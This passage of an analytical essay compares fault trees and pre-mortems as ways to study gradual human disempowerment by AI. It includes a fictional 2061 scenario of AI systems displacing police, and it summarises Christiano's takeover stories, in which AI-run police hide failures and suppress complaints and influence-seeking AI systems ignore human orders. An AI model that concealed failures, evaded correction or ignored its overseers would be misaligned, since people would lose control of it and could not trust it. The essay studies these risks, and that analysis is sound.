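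That is discouraging for applying the method to gradual disempowerment. Mechanics have seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, but no one has seen a society lose its influence to AI. Economists and political scientists know a lot about parts of the problem, but it isn't clear that this helps them as much as experience helps a mechanic. A speculative tree's lower credibility might help a little, though, because readers are less likely to assume it is complete than they would be with a diagram in a car manual.

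### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description $A$ has some support, $s(A)$, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is true, the judged probability of $A$ is

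$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

The theory also has a rule about detail. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write $H$ for the first description and $H_a$ and $H_s$ for the two parts of the second. Then

$$s(H) \le s(H_a \lor H_s) \le s(H_a) + s(H_s)$$

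where $\lor$ means "or". Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking it, generally increases its support. It may remind people of possibilities they would have missed, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind.

A catch-all branch is about as vague as a description can be, so people give it too little support. Suppose exactly one of four possible causes produced a failure, and the evidence for each is equally strong. Each should get a probability of 25 per cent. But suppose "some other cause" gets only half the support the other three would get if someone named them. A person who judges the first cause against "some other cause" will give it a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent. If they judge the other three causes the same way, the four probabilities will add up to 160 per cent.

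Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. The participants estimated the probability of each major separately, and 108 of them gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Earlier studies had also found totals that were too high among doctors and options traders.

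The estimates added up to more when the course fitted all four majors. The total was higher for statistics, which many social scientists study, than for modern physics. Evidence that made every major look plausible raised all the estimates, although a student could have only one major. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect.

Something similar could happen with estimates of AI risk. News of a much more capable AI system makes several routes to disempowerment look more plausible, and people might raise their estimate for each route without checking the total. That wouldn't always be a mistake, because the economy and the state can both fail. Their probabilities can properly rise together, and can total more than 100 per cent, unlike those for majors. But it would be a mistake to add up the estimates as though the routes were mutually exclusive, as the 2026 bow-tie preprint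 did.

Support theory implies that the number of causes listed under an OR gate in a fault tree affects people's estimates. People underestimate causes missing from a short list and may overestimate those on a long one, especially the causes that the analyst has split most finely. An analyst could split every branch to a similar degree, but it is hard to say what this means for branches as different as "the economy" and "culture".

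The theory has exceptions. It implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Unpacking can also lower a judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease, apparently because the examples were atypical. Many routes to disempowerment are unfamiliar, so listing them might make the outcome seem less likely.

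### How to run a pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people don't need to judge how much is missing from somebody else's list, because they write their own. The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular among managers. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wanted to make it safe for people with doubts about a plan to speak while there was still time to change it. The procedure goes like this:

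1. The team hears or reads the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention.
4. The team members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
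5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The team can return to the list as the work proceeds.

In *The premortem*, Collins repeats one of Klein's examples, from a project to write software for military air-campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had said nothing in earlier meetings pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The pre-mortem worked here because it got people to say what they already knew. It is much less obvious that a pre-mortem would help a group discover something that none of its members knew.

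### The claim of 30 per cent

Many descriptions of the pre-mortem include the claim that it increases people's ability to identify reasons for an outcome by 30 per cent. Klein writes that it increases their ability to "correctly identify" them. The figure comes from a paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), the only research that Klein cites. As Collins points out, people in the study produced about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could be wrong or trivial.

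The paper also doesn't show that looking back from the future helps. Mitchell and colleagues separated two things that a pre-mortem combines, temporal perspective (whether the event lies in the past or the future) and certainty (whether people take it as given that the event happens). In their first experiment, temporal perspective made little difference, while certainty made a large one. People who explained a certain event gave longer explanations and more often cited specific happenings. The second experiment suggested that certainty affected the kind of explanation people chose, not how long they spent on it.

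So the leader's announcement probably matters because it presents the failure as certain. For a pre-mortem of disempowerment, "people will certainly lose their influence" might work nearly as well as "it is 2060 and people have lost their influence". Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the rest of Klein's procedure, in which people write alone before speaking and then take turns. Those steps might be more useful than either wording, particularly in a team where people are afraid to disagree with the manager.

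The preference for specific events could be a problem when the loss of influence is gradual. People asked why a society lost its influence might think of a rigged election or a disastrous law before they thought of software gradually getting cheaper over forty years.

Asking for "every possible reason" may also have a drawback. Psychologists have found that people judge by how easily ideas come to mind as well as by their content. Thinking of three ways to fail an exam is easy, which makes failure seem likely, but the difficulty of thinking of twelve can make it seem unlikely. A long session on an unfamiliar outcome could similarly reassure participants because they ran out of ideas.

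### Experiments on pre-mortems

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) describes the first large comparison. According to Collins's summary, 178 university students, split among five conditions, evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

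Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. People are often too confident in their plans, but the experiment didn't establish that these students were, because nobody carried the plan out. The later rise in confidence is just as hard to interpret, since the students might have improved the plan or might have felt better because they had written something down.

*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared imagining that a plan had failed with imagining that it had succeeded. Fifty-three students considered a plan for changing a university email password within five days of a possible security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Ratings of how well the students understood the plan did not differ significantly.

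A second experiment, with 43 students, compared doing the pre-mortem alone with doing it in a group. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference in confidence or understanding. (The test statistic and p-value reported for confidence don't match, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither would be significant.) With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. If larger samples also showed no difference, that would suggest that much of the effect comes from the individual exercise and not from the discussion.

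Researchers at the same institution, Michigan Technological University, compared the pre-mortem with a similar exercise in which people imagine the worst case. Among 72 participants, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions, with no statistically significant difference, but the reasons were of different kinds. In another experiment, with 82 participants, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The evidence that the pre-mortem works better than other ways of imagining failure is therefore weaker than the evidence that it works better than listing pros and cons.

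Another of their experiments measured what people did with their plans. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. Teams used a pre-mortem for half the exercises and a standard military evaluation for the rest. When they used the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no more time. This is more useful evidence than a confidence rating, but it doesn't show whether the cadets had foreseen the particular problems they avoided.

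### Did they find the right causes?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closest to checking this, in an experiment that Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

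The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. They counted a risk as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. They also checked whether the team had found the "black swans", the serious, hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in the real case. Teams that used the pre-mortem found more quality risks, proposed better changes and more often identified the black swans.

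This is the best evidence in favour of pre-mortems, but it has limits. The study must have had between 17 and 25 teams, a small number for comparing two methods. An engineer who knew the history of torpedoes could have recognised the case. The study also compared pre-mortems with brainstorming, which doesn't ask people to assume failure or to check a system part by part, as a fault tree does.

Reports from real projects have no comparison group. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams (68 people) making video games over a year. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. A common worry was that the games were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

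EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, which handles nuclear materials. It praised the method for drawing out risks. But EFCOG was recommending a practice the site already used, and it didn't compare these projects with similar ones that did no pre-mortem, so it couldn't tell how many of the risks the teams would have found anyway.

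### From torpedoes to whole societies

The outcomes in these experiments all had precedents. Participants judged cars, passwords and a weapon whose history the researchers knew, and in each case somebody could have found out the right answer. People would probably be at least as bad at noticing missing causes of an outcome they have no experience of. But this is an extrapolation, and the effect of expertise suggests only the direction of any difference, not its size.

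The experiments also didn't test the most distinctive parts of fault tree analysis. The car tree had a single OR gate at the top, joining categories of causes that could each stop the car. Participants didn't have to decide whether two conditions were both necessary, which was the main difficulty with the disempowerment tree, and they didn't work out cut sets or path sets. They didn't build the tree either. The experiments can't show whether a trained analyst who follows the rule about immediate, necessary and sufficient causes would omit fewer branches.

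A group that has just done a pre-mortem on disempowerment is in a poor position to estimate how likely it is, because imagining an event can make it seem more probable. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. The same effect could explain part of the drop in confidence after a pre-mortem, whether or not the plan is good. It can't be quite that simple, though, because the students who imagined success with their passwords did not differ from the control group.

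No experiment appears to have compared fault trees with pre-mortems directly, even though Jay Russo worked on both. The existing results can't replace a direct comparison, because the fault tree studies measured how people divide probability among causes that someone else has listed, while most of the pre-mortem studies measured how many causes people list themselves or how confident they feel afterwards. A fault tree might look worse only because psychologists tested it on a task that people do badly.

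The torpedo experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. Some teams would draw a fault tree and others would hold a pre-mortem, with the same information and time, and a panel would compare the causes they listed with what really happened. For gradual disempowerment, a better case than a torpedo would be a slow institutional decline that few participants had heard of, such as a particular guild or city council losing its powers. The panel could also check whether the teams had found combinations of causes as well as single ones. However, historians might disagree about the right answer, and in every past case people lost influence to other people rather than to AI.

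## Which method better exposes necessary conditions, common causes and intervention points?

No experiment has compared fault trees with pre-mortems, so this section applies both to the same outcome. The top event of the six-event tree is "people could not redirect their society if they tried", and a pre-mortem can start from people who tried and failed. The story below is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses policing to represent public functions in general.

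> In 2061, two-thirds of voters in a rich democracy backed a plan to take policing back from AI systems, but the plan failed. The trouble began in 2031, when insurers cut premiums for companies that let AI systems approve spending, and their competitors did the same. By 2036 universities were closing accountancy courses because nobody applied. A strike by warehouse workers collapsed in 2039 after deliveries continued without them. In 2042 the treasury replaced its shrinking income tax with a levy on data centres, and ministers began to consult the owners before the public. The police stopped recruiting in 2045 because an AI system cost a fifth as much as an officer. By 2050 AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and pupils trusted AI tutors over the teachers who warned against them. The last human detectives left in 2052. In 2054 a court ordered human review of every arrest,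 so the ministry hired four reviewers, who approved 2,000 arrests a day. When a new government ordered the AI systems out of policing in 2061, nobody could run an investigation, and the data-centre owners threatened to move abroad, which would have taken away the levy revenue that funded pensions, so the government withdrew the order.

All six basic events appear in the story. Companies stop needing people (2031 and 2036), and strikes stop working (2039). The state stops needing its citizens' taxes and service (2042 and 2045), and court orders and votes lose their effect (2054 and 2061). Culture spreads without people, and teachers can't correct it (2050). But the story has no gates, so a reader can't tell whether the strike had to collapse for the vote to fail.

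### Two published stories

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano told an early story of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one of its two parts, "going out with a whimper", people use machine learning to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Companies pursue profit, police forces pursue a reported sense of security, and legislators pursue the appearance of solving problems. Over time these measures diverge from what people wanted, and police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano thinks there may be no particular point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong.

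In the other part, "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence have spread through the economy. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack makes many of them fail at once, and people can't recover. Christiano also describes a version without any visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find it ignored. Like the withdrawn order of 2061, this is a failure on demand.

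Kulveit and colleagues describe the change in the economy as a sequence of incentives and consequences, without characters. They cite competition, light regulation of AI and falling investment in human skills, and they also stress how easily AI can be copied. A company can duplicate a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The sequence ends in relative or absolute human disempowerment.

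Neither account names a country or a year. This makes both more likely to be true, and Christiano writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. But a reader can't learn from them who would have to act or by when.

### Necessary conditions

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) examines what people usually mean when they call something a cause. In one example, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

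In the notation of fault trees, $A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if $P$ occurs exactly when

$$AX + Y$$

is true, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient by itself. For the fire, $X$ is the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler, and $Y$ is every other way the fire could have started.

A member of a minimal cut set fits this definition whenever the set has at least two members and the tree has other cut sets. With an OR gate at the top, the disempowerment tree can be written as

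$$T = E_i E_x + (S_i S_x + C_i C_x)$$

Here $E_i$, "the economy no longer needs people's work and spending", corresponds to $A$, its partner $E_x$ to $X$, and the bracketed expression to $Y$. With an AND gate at the top, there is only one minimal cut set and no $Y$, so $E_i$ is necessary for the top event. Mackie calls such a factor "at least" an INUS condition.

Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, define a minimal cut set as a "necessary and sufficient" combination of failures. This wording can be confusing. Each event is necessary for its own combination to cause the top event, but a different combination could still cause it. An event is necessary for the top event only if it appears in every minimal cut set. None of the six events does under the OR gate, and all of them do under the AND gate. If the three events about society no longer needing people are really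 one event, that event is necessary under either gate.

Even then, "necessary" means only that every route in the tree requires the factor. Mackie's analysis assumes a complete list of sufficient conditions, which no analyst has for disempowerment. Some factors are also easy to replace. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, reports that by 1974 Mackie had changed "necessary part" to "non-redundant part". The treasury's levy on data centres illustrates the difference. Without some new revenue, the state would still need income tax, but a land tax might have raised that revenue just as well.

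A story usually follows only one route, so every step can look necessary. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a "single causal chain" in which institutions attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems, human deliberation starts to look inefficient, institutions delegate to AI, and people lose the skills they would need to object. But a ministry could also delegate to AI just to save money, and the later steps would follow in the same way. Neglecting slow problems may speed up the process, but it isn't necessary, even though the paper presents it as the primary mechanism.

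An analyst can test any step in a story by deleting it and asking whether the ending would change. Christiano has applied a version of this test to himself. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, told his audience that they could cut almost everything in his talk and still be left with some risk. For the 2061 story, the test might go like this:

| Scene deleted | Would the government still have withdrawn its order? |
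|---|---|
| Insurers cut premiums (2031) | Probably, since companies had other reasons to use AI |
| Accountancy courses close (2036) | Yes |
| The strike collapses (2039) | Yes, since the strike revealed a loss of leverage but didn't cause it |
| A levy replaces income tax (2042) | Probably, since the country would still have had no detectives |
| The police stop recruiting (2045) | Probably, since the owners could still have threatened to leave |
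| AI systems dominate culture (2050) | Yes, since two-thirds of voters backed the plan anyway |
| The court orders reviews (2054) | Yes |

No single scene was necessary for the ending, but the ending was avoidable. The order failed for two reasons, either of which might have been enough. It could have succeeded if the state had not depended on the levy and the police had kept recruiting. The analyst therefore has to delete scenes in pairs as well as one at a time, which adds 21 tests for seven scenes.

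*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) analyses this kind of case using a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. People watch an underwater camera online and ring the bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock operator can also watch the camera. In the paper's fault tree, the lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. If all three failures occur, correcting any one of them would still leave the lock shut, so the deletion test would count none of them as a cause. But under two of the three definitions of causation that Caltais and colleagues examine, every member of every minimal cut set that has occurred is a cause, so all three failures are causes.

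Analysts usually use cut sets to answer "what can go wrong?", while investigators ask "why has it gone wrong?" after a failure. People in a pre-mortem answer the investigators' question about a failure that hasn't happened. They could correctly list every cause in their story without finding any condition that is necessary for the outcome in general.

The deletion test does help with choosing gates, because people who have no opinion about logic gates may still have a clear opinion about whether a story would end the same way without a particular scene. Deleting the cultural scene did not change how the 2061 story ended. Anyone who agrees has rejected the AND gate at the top of the tree, which requires culture to fail as well.

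A necessary condition may also be missing from the story because everyone takes it for granted. Mackie points out that someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know why some people catch it and others don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus catch it. The virus is part of the answer to the first question but only background to the second. Similarly, the 2061 story treats capable AI as background and doesn't mention that no law required the police to keep enough detectives. An analyst who builds a tree carefully has to ask at every gate what else must be true, so they are more likely to write such conditions down. The tree is therefore the better method for finding necessary conditions, as long as the analyst can justify the gates.

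### Common causes

In the 2061 story, using AI is cheaper than employing people. This creates pressure through much of the story, although no sentence states it as a general cause. In the six-event tree, its effects would appear in three branches under different names. An analyst who develops one branch at a time could finish the tree without noticing that these effects share a cause.

Christiano states the common cause at the start. Companies, investors, police forces and legislators all go wrong because they can pursue easily measured goals more effectively than the goals people really have. The same pressure weakens the remedy of slowing down, because states that did so would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, and looking prosperous is itself an easily measured goal.

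Deleting one scene at a time is a poor way to find a cause like this, as Mackie's cricket example shows. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured. He can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either setback alone would have lost the match, so correcting only one would not have saved it, but the team would have won without the injury.

An analyst should therefore remove the suspected pressure from every scene at once. If AI systems had cost as much as people, the police would probably have kept recruiting, income tax revenue would have fallen less, and more students might have trained as accountants. But pupils might still have preferred AI tutors, which are available at any hour. Most of the story depends on the price difference, but the cultural scene may not.

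A pressure that appears in every scene of a pre-mortem might reflect only the writer's favourite explanation. It is more convincing as a common cause if several people describe it in stories they wrote separately, although they might all have read the same papers. Pre-mortems are better for noticing a possible common cause, but the analyst needs a fault tree to work out how much difference it makes.

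### Intervention points

The minimal path sets show how many basic events people have to prevent, one under the AND gate and three under the OR gate, but not where limited effort would help most.

Engineers use importance measures for that. One of the most common is Birnbaum importance, the change in the top event's probability per unit change in the probability of one basic event. Andrews and Lunt calculate it as the probability of the top event if the basic event has certainly occurred, minus the probability if it certainly has not:

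$$I(E_i) = P(T \text{ if } E_i \text{ occurs}) - P(T \text{ if } E_i \text{ does not occur})$$

Suppose again that the six basic events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. Under the AND gate, if $E_i$ has occurred, the other five must also occur, which has a probability of $0.5^5$, or 0.031. If $E_i$ has not occurred, the top event is impossible, so the importance of $E_i$ is 0.031. Under the OR gate, the two probabilities are

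$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.75^2 \approx 0.719 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.75^2 \approx 0.438$$

and the importance is 0.281. A policy that made one basic event 10 percentage points less likely would therefore lower the probability of the top event by about 0.3 points under the AND gate and 2.8 points under the OR gate.

All six events have the same importance in each version, because the tree is symmetrical and the probabilities are equal. The measure can rank them only if the analyst has some reason to give them different probabilities. Suppose the economy is very likely to stop needing people, so that $E_i$ has a probability of 0.9 and the others stay at 0.5:

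| Basic event | Importance, AND gate | Importance, OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| $E_i$: the economy no longer needs people | 0.031 | 0.281 |
| $E_x$: strikes, boycotts and donations would have no effect | 0.056 | 0.506 |
| Each event for the state and culture | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The importance of $E_i$ doesn't change, because the measure doesn't depend on an event's own probability. Under the OR gate, $E_x$ becomes by far the most important event, since deliberate action is now the only thing likely to keep the economic channel open. However, the calculation doesn't include what people can do, and strikes are hardest to protect in an economy that no longer needs workers.

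The measure also shows the value of finding a common cause. Suppose the three events about society no longer needing people are one event, and every probability is 0.5. Under the OR gate, that event has an importance of 0.875, compared with 0.125 for each of the three forms of explicit influence. Under the AND gate, all four events have an importance of 0.125, so the common cause has no priority over the others.

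Another measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing a particular event has occurred, given that the top event has. Like a pre-mortem, it starts from a failure that has already happened. When every event has a probability of 0.5, the importance of each is 43 per cent under the OR gate and 100 per cent under the AND gate.

An analyst who looks only at basic events can miss some interventions. Caltais and colleagues stress that the boxes in the middle of a tree represent real events or subsystems, and that someone could intervene there too. At the Utrecht lock, a sensor that detected fish automatically could raise the alarm even if the public and the operator were both asleep. A similar intervention for the state might be a rule that AI systems lose their authority every ten years unless a referendum renews it. People would then regain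 their influence by default, without having to demand it successfully.

The story shows who makes the decisions, which no importance measure does. "The state no longer needs its citizens' labour" has no obvious person in charge, whereas in the story a treasury designs a levy and a police force stops hiring. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who compares inventing a technology to opening a door that people may or may not walk through. The insurers, the treasury and the police likewise could each have decided differently.

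The dates in a story also suggest deadlines. Experienced detectives could have trained new recruits until 2052, but the voters didn't act until nine years later. The years are invented, but in many other versions of the story, voters would also have to act before the last people with the skill leave.

Klein adds that a pre-mortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. In the 2061 story, these include falling applications for professional courses, strikes that no longer interrupt deliveries, and a shrinking number of detectives. Another sign is that the court's four reviewers approve 2,000 arrests in an eight-hour day, spending less than a minute on each.

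Events will almost certainly take a different course, and some of these signs would then be useless. Insurance premiums matter only if insurers drive the change, while the number of detectives matters in any story in which people want to run the police again. Signs can also mislead. In Christiano's story, complaints about the police fall because the police suppress them. He also says that a society good at correcting small failures may get no medium-sized ones as a warning, so a quiet period is not good evidence of safety.

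### Combining the two methods

Jackson and colleagues recommend combining scenario building with risk estimation, and complain that researchers often do them separately. When they are done separately, estimators quantify whatever they have data for, which may not be what matters, and scenario writers produce nothing that decision-makers can use to compare risks.

Murray and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method that combines the two methods. The analyst chooses representative scenarios according to who attacks, what they attack and how, then builds a small model of each one. The model covers how often an attack starts, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. Historical data provide the starting values, and experts estimate how far AI would change them. Finally, a computer combines the estimates and their uncertainties, which helps defenders find the steps where they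 could most easily stop an attack.

This works for cyberattacks, which have attackers, targets and a historical record. Gradual disempowerment may have no attacker, and there are no past cases to provide starting values. But Jackson and colleagues also point out that building a model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks. An analyst of disempowerment could use that part of the method.

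Wisakanto and colleagues propose tracing risks in both directions, forwards from the features of an AI system and backwards from harm to society. A fault tree works only backwards. Tracing the scenario forwards as well would let analysts check whether each step gives people a reason to take the next one.

A bow-tie diagram can also combine the methods if the event in the middle is a failed attempt to redirect society. The fault tree on the left would show why the attempt failed. Stories on the right would describe what people did next, such as training new detectives or trying again with more support, and so whether they could recover or the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar approach, examining each transition on the way to catastrophe and what might block it. They warn that blocking one pathway isn't enough to judge the overall risk without also looking for other routes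 and shared weaknesses.

Nobody appears to have tested a combined procedure on gradual disempowerment. A workable order might be:

1. **Define the top event as a failure on demand.** Otherwise participants may explain different outcomes without realising it.
2. **Have each person write a dated story alone.** If they saw a tree first, they might overlook whatever it left out. At least one story should contain no dramatic event, because people tend to explain a certain failure with specific happenings.
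3. **Delete scenes, singly and in pairs.** This guards against treating every step in a story as necessary.
4. **Draw the tree, and use the deletions to choose its gates.** Where people disagree, the analyst should draw both versions, so that a disputed gate doesn't pass for a fact.
5. **Look for the same pressure in several branches and give it one name.** This prevents the analyst from counting one cause as several independent ones.
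6. **Work out the path sets and importance measures for each version.** An intervention that ranks highly under only one gate is a gamble on that gate.
7. **Give each intervention an actor, a deadline and a warning sign.** A path set may otherwise contain measures that nobody is able to carry out.
8. **Run a second pre-mortem in which the interventions are in place and the outcome happens anyway.** This guards against causes that are missing from the tree.

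If the group needs probabilities, people who haven't taken part in the pre-mortem should estimate them.

In the 2061 story, the second pre-mortem would assume that a law keeps 5,000 detectives in service and that the state doesn't depend on the levy, but that the order to remove the AI systems still fails. One participant might suggest that the detectives can't open their own case files because only the supplier's software can search them. The analyst would then add "people can't use the records without the AI systems" to the tree, and the government would have to protect people's access to the records as well.
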